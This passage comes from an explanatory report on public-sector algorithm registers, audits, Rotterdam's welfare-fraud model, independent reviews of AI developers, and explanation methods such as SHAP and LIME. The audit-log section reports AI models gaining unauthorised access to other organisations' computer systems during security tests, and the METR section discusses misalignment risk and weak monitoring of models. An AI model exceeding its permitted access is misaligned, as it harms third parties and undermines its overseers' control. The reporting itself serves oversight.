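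Definitions can also keep a system out of a register. Peljto and colleagues point out that the European Commission's non-binding guidelines give linear and logistic regression, two standard statistical methods, as examples of systems that are not AI. A formula that adds up points might then stay out of the EU database even if a computer had learned the points from past cases. The claimant is under investigation either way, so a register that covers impactful algorithms of every kind seems more useful to her.

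Comparing two lists of the same country's systems gives another hint of how much each leaves out. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (Das and Guha, 2026) matched national registers against Public Sector Tech Watch, which covers many European countries. Tech Watch held 168 Dutch records and the Dutch register held 1,507, but the researchers could confirm only nine matches. For the UK, they confirmed six. Different names and languages must have hidden some matches, and the lists define their contents differently. Even so, neither list can safely be assumed to be complete.

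### What the entries leave out

Das and Guha compared 8,368 records from registers and inventories covering 72 countries. They sorted the information that each register collects into 23 fields. Every register named the system and the organisation responsible for it, and most included a description. Only the American register had a field for appeals. Two covered risks (the Dutch and the American), two the legal basis (the French and the Dutch) and two external evaluation (the French and the American).

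A register's fields are not always filled in. The American inventory had 21 of the 23 fields, but its records had entries for only 54.9% of them on average. Argentina's had five fields, all of them completed. The ranking therefore depends on the measure: the American inventory would look excellent on the number of fields, but the Argentine one would do better on blanks, even though it covers very little information.

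The German study faced the same difficulty. Peljto and colleagues turned a 2025 proposal for a national register into a checklist and applied it to two platforms, using only publicly available information. MaKI lists AI in public administration, while Plattform Lernende Systeme mainly promotes research and industry and lists 1,305 projects. They marked each item "yes", "no", "partially" or, when an outsider could not tell, "no access".

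On the 33 items about basic information, MaKI scored 25 "yes" and the other platform 23. But MaKI's score overstates what it publishes. Its fields for data protection impact assessments were empty for every system the researchers analysed, with no reason given, yet the checklist marks the existence of an assessment "yes" and its result "partially". On the 17 items about traceability and reporting duties, MaKI scored two "yes", three "no" and 12 "no access". An outsider could not find out, for example, whether anyone has to update an entry when a system changes.

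The checklist also omits error rates, though it includes a field for a system's "added value", so a platform could fill in every field without revealing how often any of its systems is wrong. In Canada, Das and colleagues found entries that stressed accuracy or reliability for tasks prone to error, and many others with no mention of risks or limitations.

Vagueness is harder to count, but the Canadian entries offer examples. Of these entries, 24.4% did not specify the system's data practices, and others gave only "internal documents" as the source. The entry for SSAName3, a border agency tool that flags high-risk travellers and goods, is more detailed about data. The tool draws on 28 banks of personal information, more than any other system in the register. But the entry barely describes how officers review a flag, so a traveller who had been stopped could not tell whether an officer had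 assessed the flag or simply followed it.

Every register that Das and Guha compared names an organisation, so the common claim that nobody is responsible for these systems is too strong. Registers often don't name a person, however. Peljto and colleagues conclude that identifiable contacts and responsibility for the accuracy of entries remain underdeveloped in Germany, although their checklist credits both platforms with a contact person. A general address may be enough for a simple enquiry, but an overseer who wants a system changed needs to reach someone with the authority to change it.

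### A starting point for questions

People who run registers do not usually claim that publication is enough. "Registration is just the starting point," says Suzie Kewal, who heads AI and algorithm policy at the Dutch interior ministry, in Digital Government's *How Amsterdam helped shape Algorithm Register’s success* (2026). She sees the real work as the discussion that follows about safeguards and risks, including whether to stop using a system. The German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung likewise argues that a register can make critical scrutiny possible. Waag's *Algoritmeregister van de Nederlandse Overheid* suggests that an adviser can look up the algorithm that affected a client and read what safeguards the public body says it has.

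A register may do some good before anyone outside reads an entry. A 2024 Dutch study by Esther Nieuwenhuizen, which Peljto and colleagues summarise, found that filling in the register's form made civil servants think about whether a system was justified and what its legal basis was. She called this a "meaningful box-ticking exercise". But the oversight bodies and campaign groups she studied found the published information of limited use. Only 5% of entries included a fundamental rights assessment, and more than half of Dutch municipalities had registered nothing.

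So the defence works better for thin entries than for missing ones. A journalist who finds a vague entry can at least ask about it, but she may never learn that an unregistered system exists. She also needs someone to ask, and neither German platform lets people attach a question or correction to a particular entry.

A register that nobody can use has only nominal transparency. The public administration scholar David Heald distinguishes this from effective transparency, and *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* applies his distinction to public-sector AI.

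The German campaign group AlgorithmWatch (2025) wants a central, independent body to oversee the country's register and be responsible for the quality of its entries. This would address a weakness of all self-written records, where the office with the most reason to hide problems also writes the entry. The proposal that Peljto and her colleagues used as their checklist is more modest on one point, since its register would document legal and ethical reviews but not carry them out.

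### Two entries for the benefits office

Suppose that the benefits office has to register its scoring system. Both versions below describe the same system, and all the figures are invented.

| Field | Weak entry | Strong entry |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Supports efficient and careful processing of claims | Selects claims for investigation. The office investigates every claim that scores 50 points or more. |
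| Legal basis | Social security legislation | Section 14 of the Benefits Act, which allows checks on claims |
| Owner | Benefits office | Head of Claim Checks, with a direct telephone number and email address |
| Training data | (blank) | 8,000 claims investigated from 2019 to 2023. Caseworkers chose them, so they are not typical of all claims. |
| Inputs | Administrative data | Late income report, change of address, self-employment. We withhold the points for each because claimants could hide a move. Auditors can see them. |
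| Error rates | The system is highly accurate | In 2025 we received 20,000 claims and investigated the 1,000 that the system selected. We found payment errors in 300. We also checked 500 of the other claims at random and found errors in 25. |
| Human role | A human is always in the loop | Nobody reviews the score before an investigation opens. A caseworker then investigates and decides about payments. |
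| Known limits | (blank) | The system cannot tell a late report from a form that we lost. Self-employment adds points but never changes whether we investigate. |
| Route of appeal | See our website | Write to the Claim Checks team within six weeks to correct a fact or object to the investigation |

The weak entry proves that a system exists, so a journalist could use it to support a freedom-of-information request, but she would have to guess what to request. She could not tell from the stated purpose that the system triggers investigations, and she could not test the claim that it is "highly accurate".

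With the strong entry, she could start by calculating how often the system is wrong. Seven in ten investigations found nothing, so 700 people were investigated even though they had been paid the right amount. In a sample of 500 claims that the system passed over, 25 (5%) had errors, which implies about 950 errors among all 19,000 such claims. The system therefore caught 300 of roughly 1,250 errors, or 24%. The sample is small, so the true share could be several points higher or lower, but the office is clearly missing most of the errors.

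It is fairer to compare the system with random selection. About 6% of all claims contained an error, so investigating 1,000 claims at random would have turned up around 60 errors, while the system found 300. An overseer might reasonably conclude that the system is much better than chance and still ask whether that justifies 700 fruitless investigations.

Readers could use other fields in different ways. A data protection authority could ask why the office collects information about self-employment if it never affects the result. A lawyer could check whether section 14 allows an investigation that no person has approved. An adviser whose client posted her form on time would learn that a lost form can trigger the system, and where to send proof of postage.

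The office has given a reason for withholding the points, and an auditor can test it. This is better than leaving a blank, because readers can't tell whether a blank is deliberate. But the office also counted its own errors, and it might have missed some or been too lenient about what counted as one. An auditor would need the case files from both groups to check.

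## Letting outsiders test a system: logs, access and audits

An audit is a structured examination of a system by someone other than the team that built it. To check the benefits office's error count, an auditor needs records that the office made at the time of each decision. If those records are missing, she has little to examine, even with a right of access.

### What a log must contain

Suppose the office investigated the claimant with 65 points in March. In June it dropped the last term of its formula, the one that adds 20 points when a late report and a change of address occur together. An auditor who arrives in September and runs the claimant's details through the current formula gets 45, which is below the threshold of 50. She might wrongly suspect that somebody picked the claimant by hand. To reconstruct the decision, she needs five things from the log:

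- Inputs: the values that the system used on the day, and where each came from. If the office later finds a lost form and corrects the file, the claimant's score drops to 25, and the corrected file no longer accounts for the investigation.
- Model version: the March formula, in a form that the auditor can still run.
- Score: the 65 points that the system calculated. If the auditor's own calculation gives another figure, either the log is wrong or she has the wrong formula.
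- Threshold: 50 points on that day. An office short of staff might raise it to 70 for a month, and a score of 65 would then lead to nothing.
- Human action: who opened the file, what they could see, whether they overruled the system and why, and what the investigation found.

The office also has to log the claims that the system did not flag. Otherwise the auditor sees only the people the office investigated and cannot compare them with anyone else.

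Old logs can expose faults that nobody suspected at the time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems during security tests. The models' instructions described the tests as simulations without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts of its models' activity. It discovered the fourth, from January 2026, only in August, when staff gathering transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, noticed a set that the search had missed. The AI Act requires deployers to keep logs for at least six months, so an organisation that kept them only that long might have deleted the January transcripts before August.

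### Four kinds of access

An auditor may be able to query the system, read its logs and data, examine the model itself, or go through the organisation's documents and talk to its staff. The table applies these methods to the benefits office.

| Access | What the auditor can do | A fault she could find | A fault she could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions to the system only | Submit invented cases and read the scores | A late report and a move together add 20 extra points | The office loses forms and records them as late |
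| Logs and data | Recompute past scores and compare groups of claimants | The system flags honest people in one group far more often | A rule that no past case has triggered |
| The model itself | Read the formula or the code and run as many tests as she likes | An input that matters only in a rare combination | Caseworkers ignore the instructions for use |
| Papers and staff | Read contracts, complaints and test reports, and interview people | Nobody is responsible for the system, or managers ignored a warning | An error in the formula that the staff do not know about |

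If the formula has three yes-or-no inputs, an auditor can test all eight possible cases. With 315 such inputs, the number of possible cases has 95 digits, so she has to guess which ones might reveal a problem. She also has to take the office's word that the system she is testing is the one that scores real claimants. If she has the logs too, she can resubmit old cases and check whether the scores match.

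Organisations sometimes resist giving outsiders access by saying that their system is a black box an auditor couldn't understand. The computer scientist Joshua Kroll rejects this excuse in *The fallacy of inscrutability* (2018). He argues that people can always understand a system through its design, purpose, inputs, outputs and results, even if they cannot follow every internal step. For example, an advertising company may be unable to say why one person saw a particular advertisement, but it knows that the advertising system makes money, which is why it keeps paying for it.

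By the same reasoning, an office that uses a scoring system has decided that the system is good enough for the job. An auditor can ask for the evidence behind that decision. If the office has none, Kroll would attribute this to a choice by the people in charge and call it malpractice.

This seems right about a benefits score, where an auditor can compare the system's selections with what investigators found. It is less convincing when the worry is how a model would behave in a new situation, because past results may be a poor guide. Kroll accepts that it is generally hard to understand how models learned from data work. He answers that their owners should test them more carefully or design them differently, which is good advice for a builder but does not help an auditor who faces a finished system.

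### An unfair pattern behind true explanations

Kroll also objects that a right to individual explanations does not address unfairness between groups. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the benefits office receives 10,000 claims in the first half of 2026, from people in either Group X or Group Y. A claimant counts as honest here if her claim contains no error.

| | Group X | Group Y | Everyone |
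|---|---|---|---|
| Claimants | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Honest claimants | 7,600 | 1,900 | 9,500 |
| Honest claimants whom the system flags | 304 | 228 | 532 |
| Share of honest claimants flagged | 4% | 12% | 5.6% |
| All claimants flagged | 400 | 300 | 700 |
| Flagged claims with an error | 96 | 72 | 168 |
| Share of flagged claims with an error | 24% | 24% | 24% |

An honest claimant in Group Y is three times as likely to face an investigation as an honest claimant in Group X. The overall rate of 5.6% hides this because four in five honest claimants belong to Group X, where the rate is 4%.

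All 532 honest people could receive a true and clear letter saying that the office chose them because they reported income late and changed address. Perhaps people in Group Y meet both conditions more often because they rent on shorter leases and their employers issue payslips late. No letter would mention that, because each one compares a single claimant with the rule. Even if all 532 people read one another's letters, they would not know how many honest people in each group the system had not chosen.

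The office has the same difficulty. It investigates everyone whom the system flags, so it can count the 304 and the 228 directly. But it cannot count all the honest claimants in each group, because it does not investigate most of them. It can only estimate their number by investigating some claims at random, whatever their score. Suppose it draws 400 claims from each group and finds errors in 20 from each group. This 5% error rate suggests that about 7,600 people in Group X and 1,900 in Group Y are honest.

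Without the random checks, the office's own records could make the gap in flagging rates look justified. The system flags 15% of Group Y and 5% of Group X, yet investigators find errors in 24% of flagged claims from either group. A manager could argue from this that people in Group Y make more mistakes. The random checks are strong evidence against this, because they found errors equally often in both groups. Samples of this size could rule out a threefold difference, though not a modest one. The checks also show that careless or dishonest people are much less likely to be caught if they are in Group X, where the system catches only 24 of every 100 errors, compared with about 72 in Group Y.

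Random checks would burden honest people, who would be the subject of about 760 of those 800 investigations. An office can reduce this burden by keeping the checks short or using reviews that the law already requires. It also has to know who belongs to which group, which is difficult if the group depends on something its forms do not ask about, such as ethnic origin.

### Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model

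Dutch municipalities must periodically re-examine people who receive *bijstand*, a long-term benefit for people who can work but cannot find a job and no longer qualify for unemployment insurance. Municipalities have chosen whom to re-examine through random selection, expert judgment and tips from other residents. Rotterdam also built a machine-learning model for this with the consultancy Accenture. The model calculated risk scores from 315 inputs, including age, missed appointments and the number of people sharing a recipient's household costs. In 2019 the city used it to launch 22% of its fraud investigations, although it was officially still a pilot.

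Buszydlik, Altmeyer and colleagues (2026) at Delft University of Technology reconstructed the case from public documents in *Understanding the Affordances and Constraints of Explainable AI in Safety-Critical Contexts*. As far as they know, the public first learned of the model in 2021 from the Rotterdam Court of Audit. The Court of Audit found that nobody had clear responsibility for the whole system and that the welfare department was not open enough with benefit recipients. The city stopped using the model that year.

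Lighthouse Reports, an investigative journalism organisation, asked dozens of cities about their fraud-detection systems. Only Rotterdam was willing to share its code. In 2023 the journalists reported that Rotterdam's model performed poorly and selected people from vulnerable groups, such as migrants and single mothers, significantly more often than expected. They published the code, the model file and the training data so that anyone could repeat their tests.

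The Delft researchers think this bias probably came from the training data. The model was trained on data about people whom experts had chosen for re-examination, so groups the experts already suspected may have been overrepresented. Random selection would have avoided this. Rotterdam's data scientists had built tools to measure whether the model treated groups unequally, but the people running it never actively applied them. An auditor who saw only the tools could easily have assumed that somebody used them.

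To look for faults outside the model, the researchers used a method from system safety, the branch of engineering that studies how accidents arise from the way people, rules and machines interact. They mapped who was supposed to control each step, then asked what would happen if a person or the model failed to act, acted at the wrong time or did something harmful. This led them to five hazards:

- The data included inputs that were subjective or had no clear link to the purpose of the checks.
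- Staff could not understand the model well enough to recognise and correct its mistakes.
- The city did not tell people that a model had selected them.
- People who depend on a benefit for basic needs may be reluctant to complain, so warnings reach the city late.
- The model could select the same person again after an investigation had found nothing wrong.

The researchers then assumed the best possible explanations, accurate and meaningful to the reader. Even these could reasonably ease only two of the hazards: the staff's difficulty in correcting the model and the obstacles to complaining. A simpler model would not have solved the problem either, because most readers could not follow a formula with 315 inputs, however it combined them. To stop repeated investigations, for example, the city could have had staff check when a person was last investigated before opening a new case.

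The researchers identified these five hazards by reasoning about what could go wrong, and they did not measure how much harm each caused. The welfare department declined an interview, and some links in the researchers' map are assumptions. Two of the hazards rest on reported events. The Court of Audit found that the city had not told people about the model, and journalists reported that some recipients went through several investigations.

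Rotterdam's openness also brought it bad publicity that cities with secret systems avoided. As long as access is voluntary, outsiders will mostly examine systems whose owners accept that risk, and may learn little about the rest.

### What METR saw at Anthropic

The developers of the most advanced AI models hold most of the evidence about how dangerous those models are. In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report with parts removed. In one section, it argued that misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, posed a low risk of catastrophic harm.

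Three METR researchers read the internal version of Anthropic's Risk Report and published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Their best guess, like Anthropic's, was that the risk from misalignment was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and thought the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

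The private material therefore changed their view of why the risk was low, and someone who read only the public material could easily have given the monitoring too much credit. This matters because the limits of today's models will not protect people once models become more capable, whereas good monitoring still might.

The review was fairly light and used only the internal report. METR had much wider access for a second assessment, which covered how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

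The public and private versions also differed on how much AI had sped up research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the public version described the speed-up as significant but said AI had not yet doubled the pace of research. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was a factor just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but wrote that a figure above two was plausible. METR used the private figures to calculate that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was arguably accurate, but readers could not tell from it how close the estimate was to two.

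The public still cannot check most of METR's reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to keep confidential information from helping other AI developers. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose where they depended on the missing evidence. This is better than silent deletion, but readers have to take METR's word in place of Anthropic's.

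Even people with access found the evidence hard to interpret. Much of what Anthropic removed had several plausible interpretations, and researchers on both sides were very unsure how to put the evidence together. Kroll's argument that owners understand their systems well enough to answer for them looks weaker here than for a benefits score.

### What an auditor needs besides access

An auditor without the right skills can miss a fault even with access to every document. In an earlier review, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's February report, which argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Part of the evidence was a survey of how staff used the model. METR objected that the survey had too few respondents and badly framed questions, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion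 based on the report's evidence alone, but it agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

An evaluator's independence is harder to judge. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's, and said that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they examine. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment for the research assessment. It did accept free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse data, so its assessment of the company relied partly on the company's product.

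An auditor can depend on a company for more than money. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. He quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. He compares this with accountancy, where having lived with or dated the people being audited would usually count as a conflict of interest. He also thinks that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

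Gyges wrote in September 2026, before METR published either of its autumn reviews. Those reviews contained findings that Anthropic is unlikely to have welcomed, which is some evidence that friendship did not stop the reviewers from reporting problems. It does not show that they would be equally frank if a finding threatened their access. His point about staffing also has some merit, since the research assessment had the equivalent of two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks. When Anthropic widened its own search for security incidents, it used software to go through about 481 million transcripts.

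His objection about authority is the hardest to answer. METR could tell the public that a warning threshold had plausibly been crossed, but it could not make Anthropic do anything about it. In the October review, Anthropic could even have vetoed the text or removed any part of it, though it chose to do neither. Publicity can put pressure on a company, but it may fail if the company does not care about its reputation.

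An auditor at the benefits office could face the same problem. Suppose she finds that the system flags honest people in Group Y three times as often. If the office hired her and owns her report, the head of Claim Checks can keep it private and do nothing about it. Her contract should therefore let her publish her findings, stop the office from ending her access early because it dislikes her findings, and set a date by which the office must reply. She should also be free to send the figures to an equality body, a data protection authority or a court, since she cannot order the office to change the formula.

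## Computing the reasons for a single decision

An auditor may be able to show that the benefits office flags too many honest people in one group, but the claimant with 65 points will still want to know why the office flagged her. To answer her, the office can either use a model that people can read, which already contains the reasons, or use a model that nobody can read and run a second program that computes reasons for each decision afterwards.

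In *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, Mittelstadt calls these intrinsic and post hoc interpretability. Researchers often call a simpler model that imitates a complex one an explanation. He finds this confusing and considers the simpler model a tool for deriving statements about the original. He also reports computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's influential position that organisations should use readable models unless someone demonstrates that doing so would significantly reduce accuracy. Under that rule, a company selling the office an unreadable system would first have to show how many more errors the system catches than a readable one.

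### Models that people can read

The simplest readable model is a points table, where each fact about a claimant adds a fixed number of points to a total. The office's formula is almost one, but it needs an extra line for the 20 points it adds when a claimant has both a late report and a move. A caseworker can check the claimant's 65 points by hand.

A rule list is a series of if-then tests that the reader works through until one applies. For the benefits office, a short list is enough: "If the claimant reported income late and changed address, investigate. Otherwise, do not." This gives the right decision in all eight cases and makes it obvious that self-employment is irrelevant, which a reader of the points table has to work out. But the list is correct only while the threshold is 50. If the office lowered it to 30, the rule would become "If the claimant reported income late, investigate."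 A rule list also does not rank claimants, so an office with too few investigators could not use it to start with the highest scores. Decision trees are similar, but each answer determines the next question.

An additive model extends the points table to inputs that can take many values. Suppose the office knew how many days late each report was. The model could then have a curve that gives 5 points for one day, 15 for a fortnight and 20 for a month or more. To score a claimant, the reader finds the height of each curve at her values and adds them up:

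Score = base + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Here x₁ is the first input and f₁ is its curve. Some additive models include terms for pairs of inputs, as the office's formula does for late reports and moves. People can inspect each of these pair terms as a coloured grid. The explainable boosting machine (EBM), which *FlagGAM* (2026) lists among the main additive models, learns its curves from past cases by combining many small decision trees.

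Even a model of a readable type can be unreadable if it has as many inputs as Rotterdam's welfare model. *BAM* (Koike, 2026) argues that the pair terms learned by EBMs and similar models are also often too jagged to interpret or compare with what experts know about the subject. It proposes allowing each pair term only a simple shape, like a single smooth hill. On six datasets, the resulting models were about as accurate as standard additive models without pair terms and nearly as accurate as those with them.

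### What readability costs in accuracy

The best unreadable models have a clear lead in the broadest current comparison, *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025). *TabArena* is a public leaderboard for models that predict from tables of data, such as a benefits office's records. It uses 51 datasets, selected from 1,053 because they represent real prediction tasks. Models are ranked by Elo rating, a system borrowed from chess, in which a model rated 400 points above another should beat it on about 91% of datasets.

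*TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives the standings of 99 entries in autumn 2026. The table shows four of them, and its last column is derived from the ratings.

| Model | Type | Elo rating | Expected share of wins against the EBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular | Unreadable; a foundation model that learned in advance from a very large number of tables | 1,957 | 98% |
| LightGBM | Unreadable; adds up a large number of decision trees | 1,411 | 71% |
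| EBM | Additive | 1,254 | – |
| Linear model | Much like a points table | 988 | 18% |

The EBM's rating is for a blend of several versions with different settings, which is harder to interpret than a single model. With default settings, the EBM scored about 1,190.

Elo ratings record how often a model wins but not by how much. The same leaderboard also estimates, for each method, how much switching to the best method for each dataset would reduce error. The estimated reduction is about 21% for the EBM, 17% for LightGBM and 4% for Kumo-Tabular. The EBM is therefore fairly close to the tree-based methods that dominated this kind of prediction for years, and further behind the newest models.

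The gap can be negligible on a particular task. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) compared an EBM with nine other models. The EBM scored 0.8430, against 0.8439 for the tree-based CatBoost and 0.8440 for the foundation model TabICL. The researchers had decided beforehand that a difference of less than 0.005 would not matter. The EBM produced predictions for 88,413 people in a tenth of a second, while TabICL took 19 minutes on a graphics processor.

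Earlier studies had already questioned whether readable models perform much worse. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off*, tested seven additive models against seven standard ones on 20 datasets and disputed the usual assumption that additive models are less accurate. The review *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a study of 16 drug-research tasks in which readable models lost only a limited amount of performance. It also describes a public-policy study that found no direct trade-off, but also found that readable models were not automatically more explainable. Most of this work predates the strongest foundation models, so it no longer supports a general claim that readable models are just as accurate.

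The choice of readable model seems to matter less when an office needs a yes-or-no prediction, such as whether a claim contains an error. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, tested seven readable methods on 79 datasets of this kind. The EBM did slightly better than the others, one simple method did badly, and the results of the rest largely overlapped. No property of a dataset reliably predicted which method would do best. A program that searches for the smallest good decision tree produced much smaller trees than the usual method and was only slightly less accurate. It took about a hundred times as long to train, but that hardly matters to an office that retrains its model once a year. The study did not include any unreadable models, so its results can't show how much accuracy, if any, is lost by requiring a readable one.

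The benefits office would learn most from its own records. It could train an EBM and a foundation model on the same past claims, then compare them on newer claims that it had selected at random and checked. Suppose the EBM finds errors in 300 of every 1,000 claims it selects. If the foundation model finds 310, the office would struggle to justify giving up a model that anyone can check. If it finds 450, the office would investigate 150 fewer people with correct claims for every 1,000 selected, and those people might well prefer the unreadable model.

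### Shapley values: sharing out a score

Suppose the office buys a model that nobody can read, and it happens to give the same scores as the familiar formula. Staff can only submit cases and see the scores. They want to know how much each fact contributed to the claimant's 65 points.

A common method uses Shapley values, which come from game theory, where they divide a payout among players who earned it together. *Generating Counterfactual and Contrastive Explanations using SHAP* (2019) treats the inputs as the players and the prediction as the payout. The calculation needs a reference case, such as a claimant who reported on time, has not moved and is not self-employed. She scores 10, which leaves 55 points to divide among the inputs.

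The office starts with the reference claimant and changes one input at a time to match the real claimant, noting how much the score rises each time. The size of each rise depends on the order. If the office changes the late report first, the score rises from 10 to 30, so the office attributes 20 points to lateness. If it changes the address first, changing the late report then raises the score from 20 to 60, so it attributes 40 points to lateness. The extra 20 points for the combination are added to whichever of the two inputs the office changes second. To avoid favouring one order, the office tries all six and averages the points for each input.

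| Order of changes | Late report (L) | Change of address (A) | Self-employment (S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| L, A, S | 20 | 30 | 5 |
| L, S, A | 20 | 30 | 5 |
| A, L, S | 40 | 10 | 5 |
| A, S, L | 40 | 10 | 5 |
| S, L, A | 20 | 30 | 5 |
| S, A, L | 40 | 10 | 5 |
| Average | 30 | 20 | 5 |

The three averages are the feature contributions, and they add up to 55. In effect, the late report and the move each receive half of the 20 points for their combination.

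The general formula does the same thing without listing every order. Let n be the number of inputs and T any group of inputs that does not include input i. Let t be the number of inputs in T, and let v(T) be the score when the inputs in T have the claimant's values and all the others have the reference values. Then:

Contribution of i = sum over every T of [t! × (n − t − 1)! / n!] × [v(T with i) − v(T)]

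The second bracket is the rise in the score when input i joins the group. The first is the share of all orders in which exactly the inputs in T come before i. (The exclamation mark means a factorial, so 3! is 3 × 2 × 1.) For the late report, there are four possible groups:

- Nothing else has changed: the share is 1/3 and the rise is 20.
- Only the address has changed: the share is 1/6 and the rise is 40.
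- Only self-employment has changed: the share is 1/6 and the rise is 20.
- Both have changed: the share is 1/3 and the rise is 40.

Multiplying each rise by its share and adding the results gives 30, as before.

Lundberg and Lee (2017) justify this division in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They show that, among methods that describe a prediction as a base value plus one contribution for each input, only Shapley values meet three conditions. The base value and the contributions must add up to the actual score. An input that stays at its reference value must get a contribution of zero. If the model changes so that an input makes at least as much difference as before, whatever the other inputs are, its contribution must not fall.

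SHAP is a version of this method with widely used software. Hundreds of inputs form far too many groups to try them all, so the software estimates the answer from a sample. SHAP usually starts from the average prediction across many people instead of a single reference case.

Computing this average requires choosing values for the inputs that the office has not yet filled in. Lundberg and Lee's definition uses the values that are likely given the inputs already known. Suppose the formula ignored self-employment, but self-employed people often reported late. Learning that someone was self-employed would then raise her expected score, so self-employment would receive some points even though the formula never used it. Programmers often avoid this by treating the inputs as unrelated, but the software may then score people who could not exist, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years of pension contributions.

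### How the reference case changes the reasons

The reference claimant had not moved. If the office instead compares the real claimant with someone who has also moved, but who reported on time and is not self-employed, the starting score is 20. Both have moved, so the change of address now contributes nothing. The late report contributes 40 and self-employment 5.

The table shows four possible references. For the last one, suppose that 30% of claimants report late, 20% move and 10% are self-employed, and that these facts are unrelated.

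| Reference | Starting score | Late report | Change of address | Self-employment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No late report, no move, not self-employed | 10 | 30 | 20 | 5 |
| Moved, but otherwise the same | 20 | 40 | 0 | 5 |
| Reported late, but otherwise the same | 30 | 0 | 30 | 5 |
| The average claimant | 19.7 | 22.4 | 18.4 | 4.5 |

Every row correctly accounts for the same 65 points. The second row gives the change of address zero points because it compares the claimant with other people who moved. If she had not moved, she would have scored 35 and the office would not have investigated her. But if the office used that row to write "Your change of address added nothing to your score", most readers would take this to mean that they would have been investigated even if they had not moved.

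Managers who were embarrassed about penalising people for moving house could exploit this by choosing a reference claimant who had moved. The change of address would then drop off the list of reasons, and the arithmetic would still be correct. An American lender could shorten its list of principal reasons for refusing credit in the same way.

The right reference case depends on the question. Mittelstadt describes a tradition in philosophy that treats an explanation as an answer to why one thing happened rather than another, and the reference case is that other thing. If the claimant asks why the office chose her and not someone with nothing unusual on file, the first row gives the answer. If she asks why it did not choose her neighbour, who also moved, the second row is better. For a standard letter, the first reference seems safest, because none of the facts that counted against her can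 drop out of the explanation. The office should choose it before any case comes up, publish it, and mention the comparison in the letter.

Even with a good reference, contributions are easy to misread. The claimant may subtract the 20 points for her move from 65 and conclude that she would have scored 45 without it. She would actually have scored 35, because without the move she would also have lost the full 20 points for the combination. Both scores are below the threshold of 50, so the mistake does no harm here. With a threshold of 40, she would have wrongly concluded that the move made no difference to the outcome.

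The contributions also show how the score reached 65, which is not quite what she asked. A letter that listed self-employment as a reason because of its 5 points would lead her to dispute something irrelevant.

### LIME: a simple model around one case

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced, is the other well-known way to compute contributions. Its name stands for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", and "model-agnostic" means that it works with any model. The idea is that a complicated model may behave simply in the neighbourhood of a single case, just as a short stretch of a curve looks almost straight. The program works as follows:

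1. It makes many variants of the case by changing some of the inputs.
2. It runs the unreadable model on each variant and records the result.
3. It gives more weight to the variants that are most like the original case.
4. It fits a simple model to the results, usually a points table with only a few inputs.
5. It presents the points in that table as the explanation.

To fit the simple model, the program looks for the one that makes this total as small as possible:

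Sum over all variants z of [π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²] + Ω(g)

Here f(z) is the real model's score and g(z) is the simple model's score, so the squared difference measures how poorly the simple model fits the real one. The weight π(z) is larger for variants close to the original case. Ω(g) penalizes complexity, which keeps the simple model short.

With only three inputs, the office can use all eight possible cases instead of a sample. If all eight have equal weight, the best-fitting points table starts at 5 and adds 30 points for the late report, 20 for the move and 5 for self-employment. These contributions equal the Shapley values for the first reference claimant, but with the starting 5 points they total 60, while the actual score is 65. A plain points table cannot match all eight scores exactly because it cannot reproduce the effect of the combination.

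Suppose that each difference from the claimant cuts a case's weight to a quarter. The contributions become 36 points for the late report, 26 for the move and 5 for self-employment, starting from −2.8, for a total of 64.2. As the neighbourhood shrinks further, the contributions of the late report and the move approach 40 and 30, the points she would lose by changing either one alone. Someone therefore has to choose how wide the neighbourhood should be, and that choice affects the answer just as the reference case affects Shapley values.

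Lundberg and Lee show that LIME would produce Shapley values if it used a particular set of weights. In this example, those weights force the simple model to give exactly 10 points to the reference claimant and exactly 65 to the real one, while the six cases in between get equal weight. LIME's usual settings, which are rules of thumb, don't guarantee that the contributions add up to the score.

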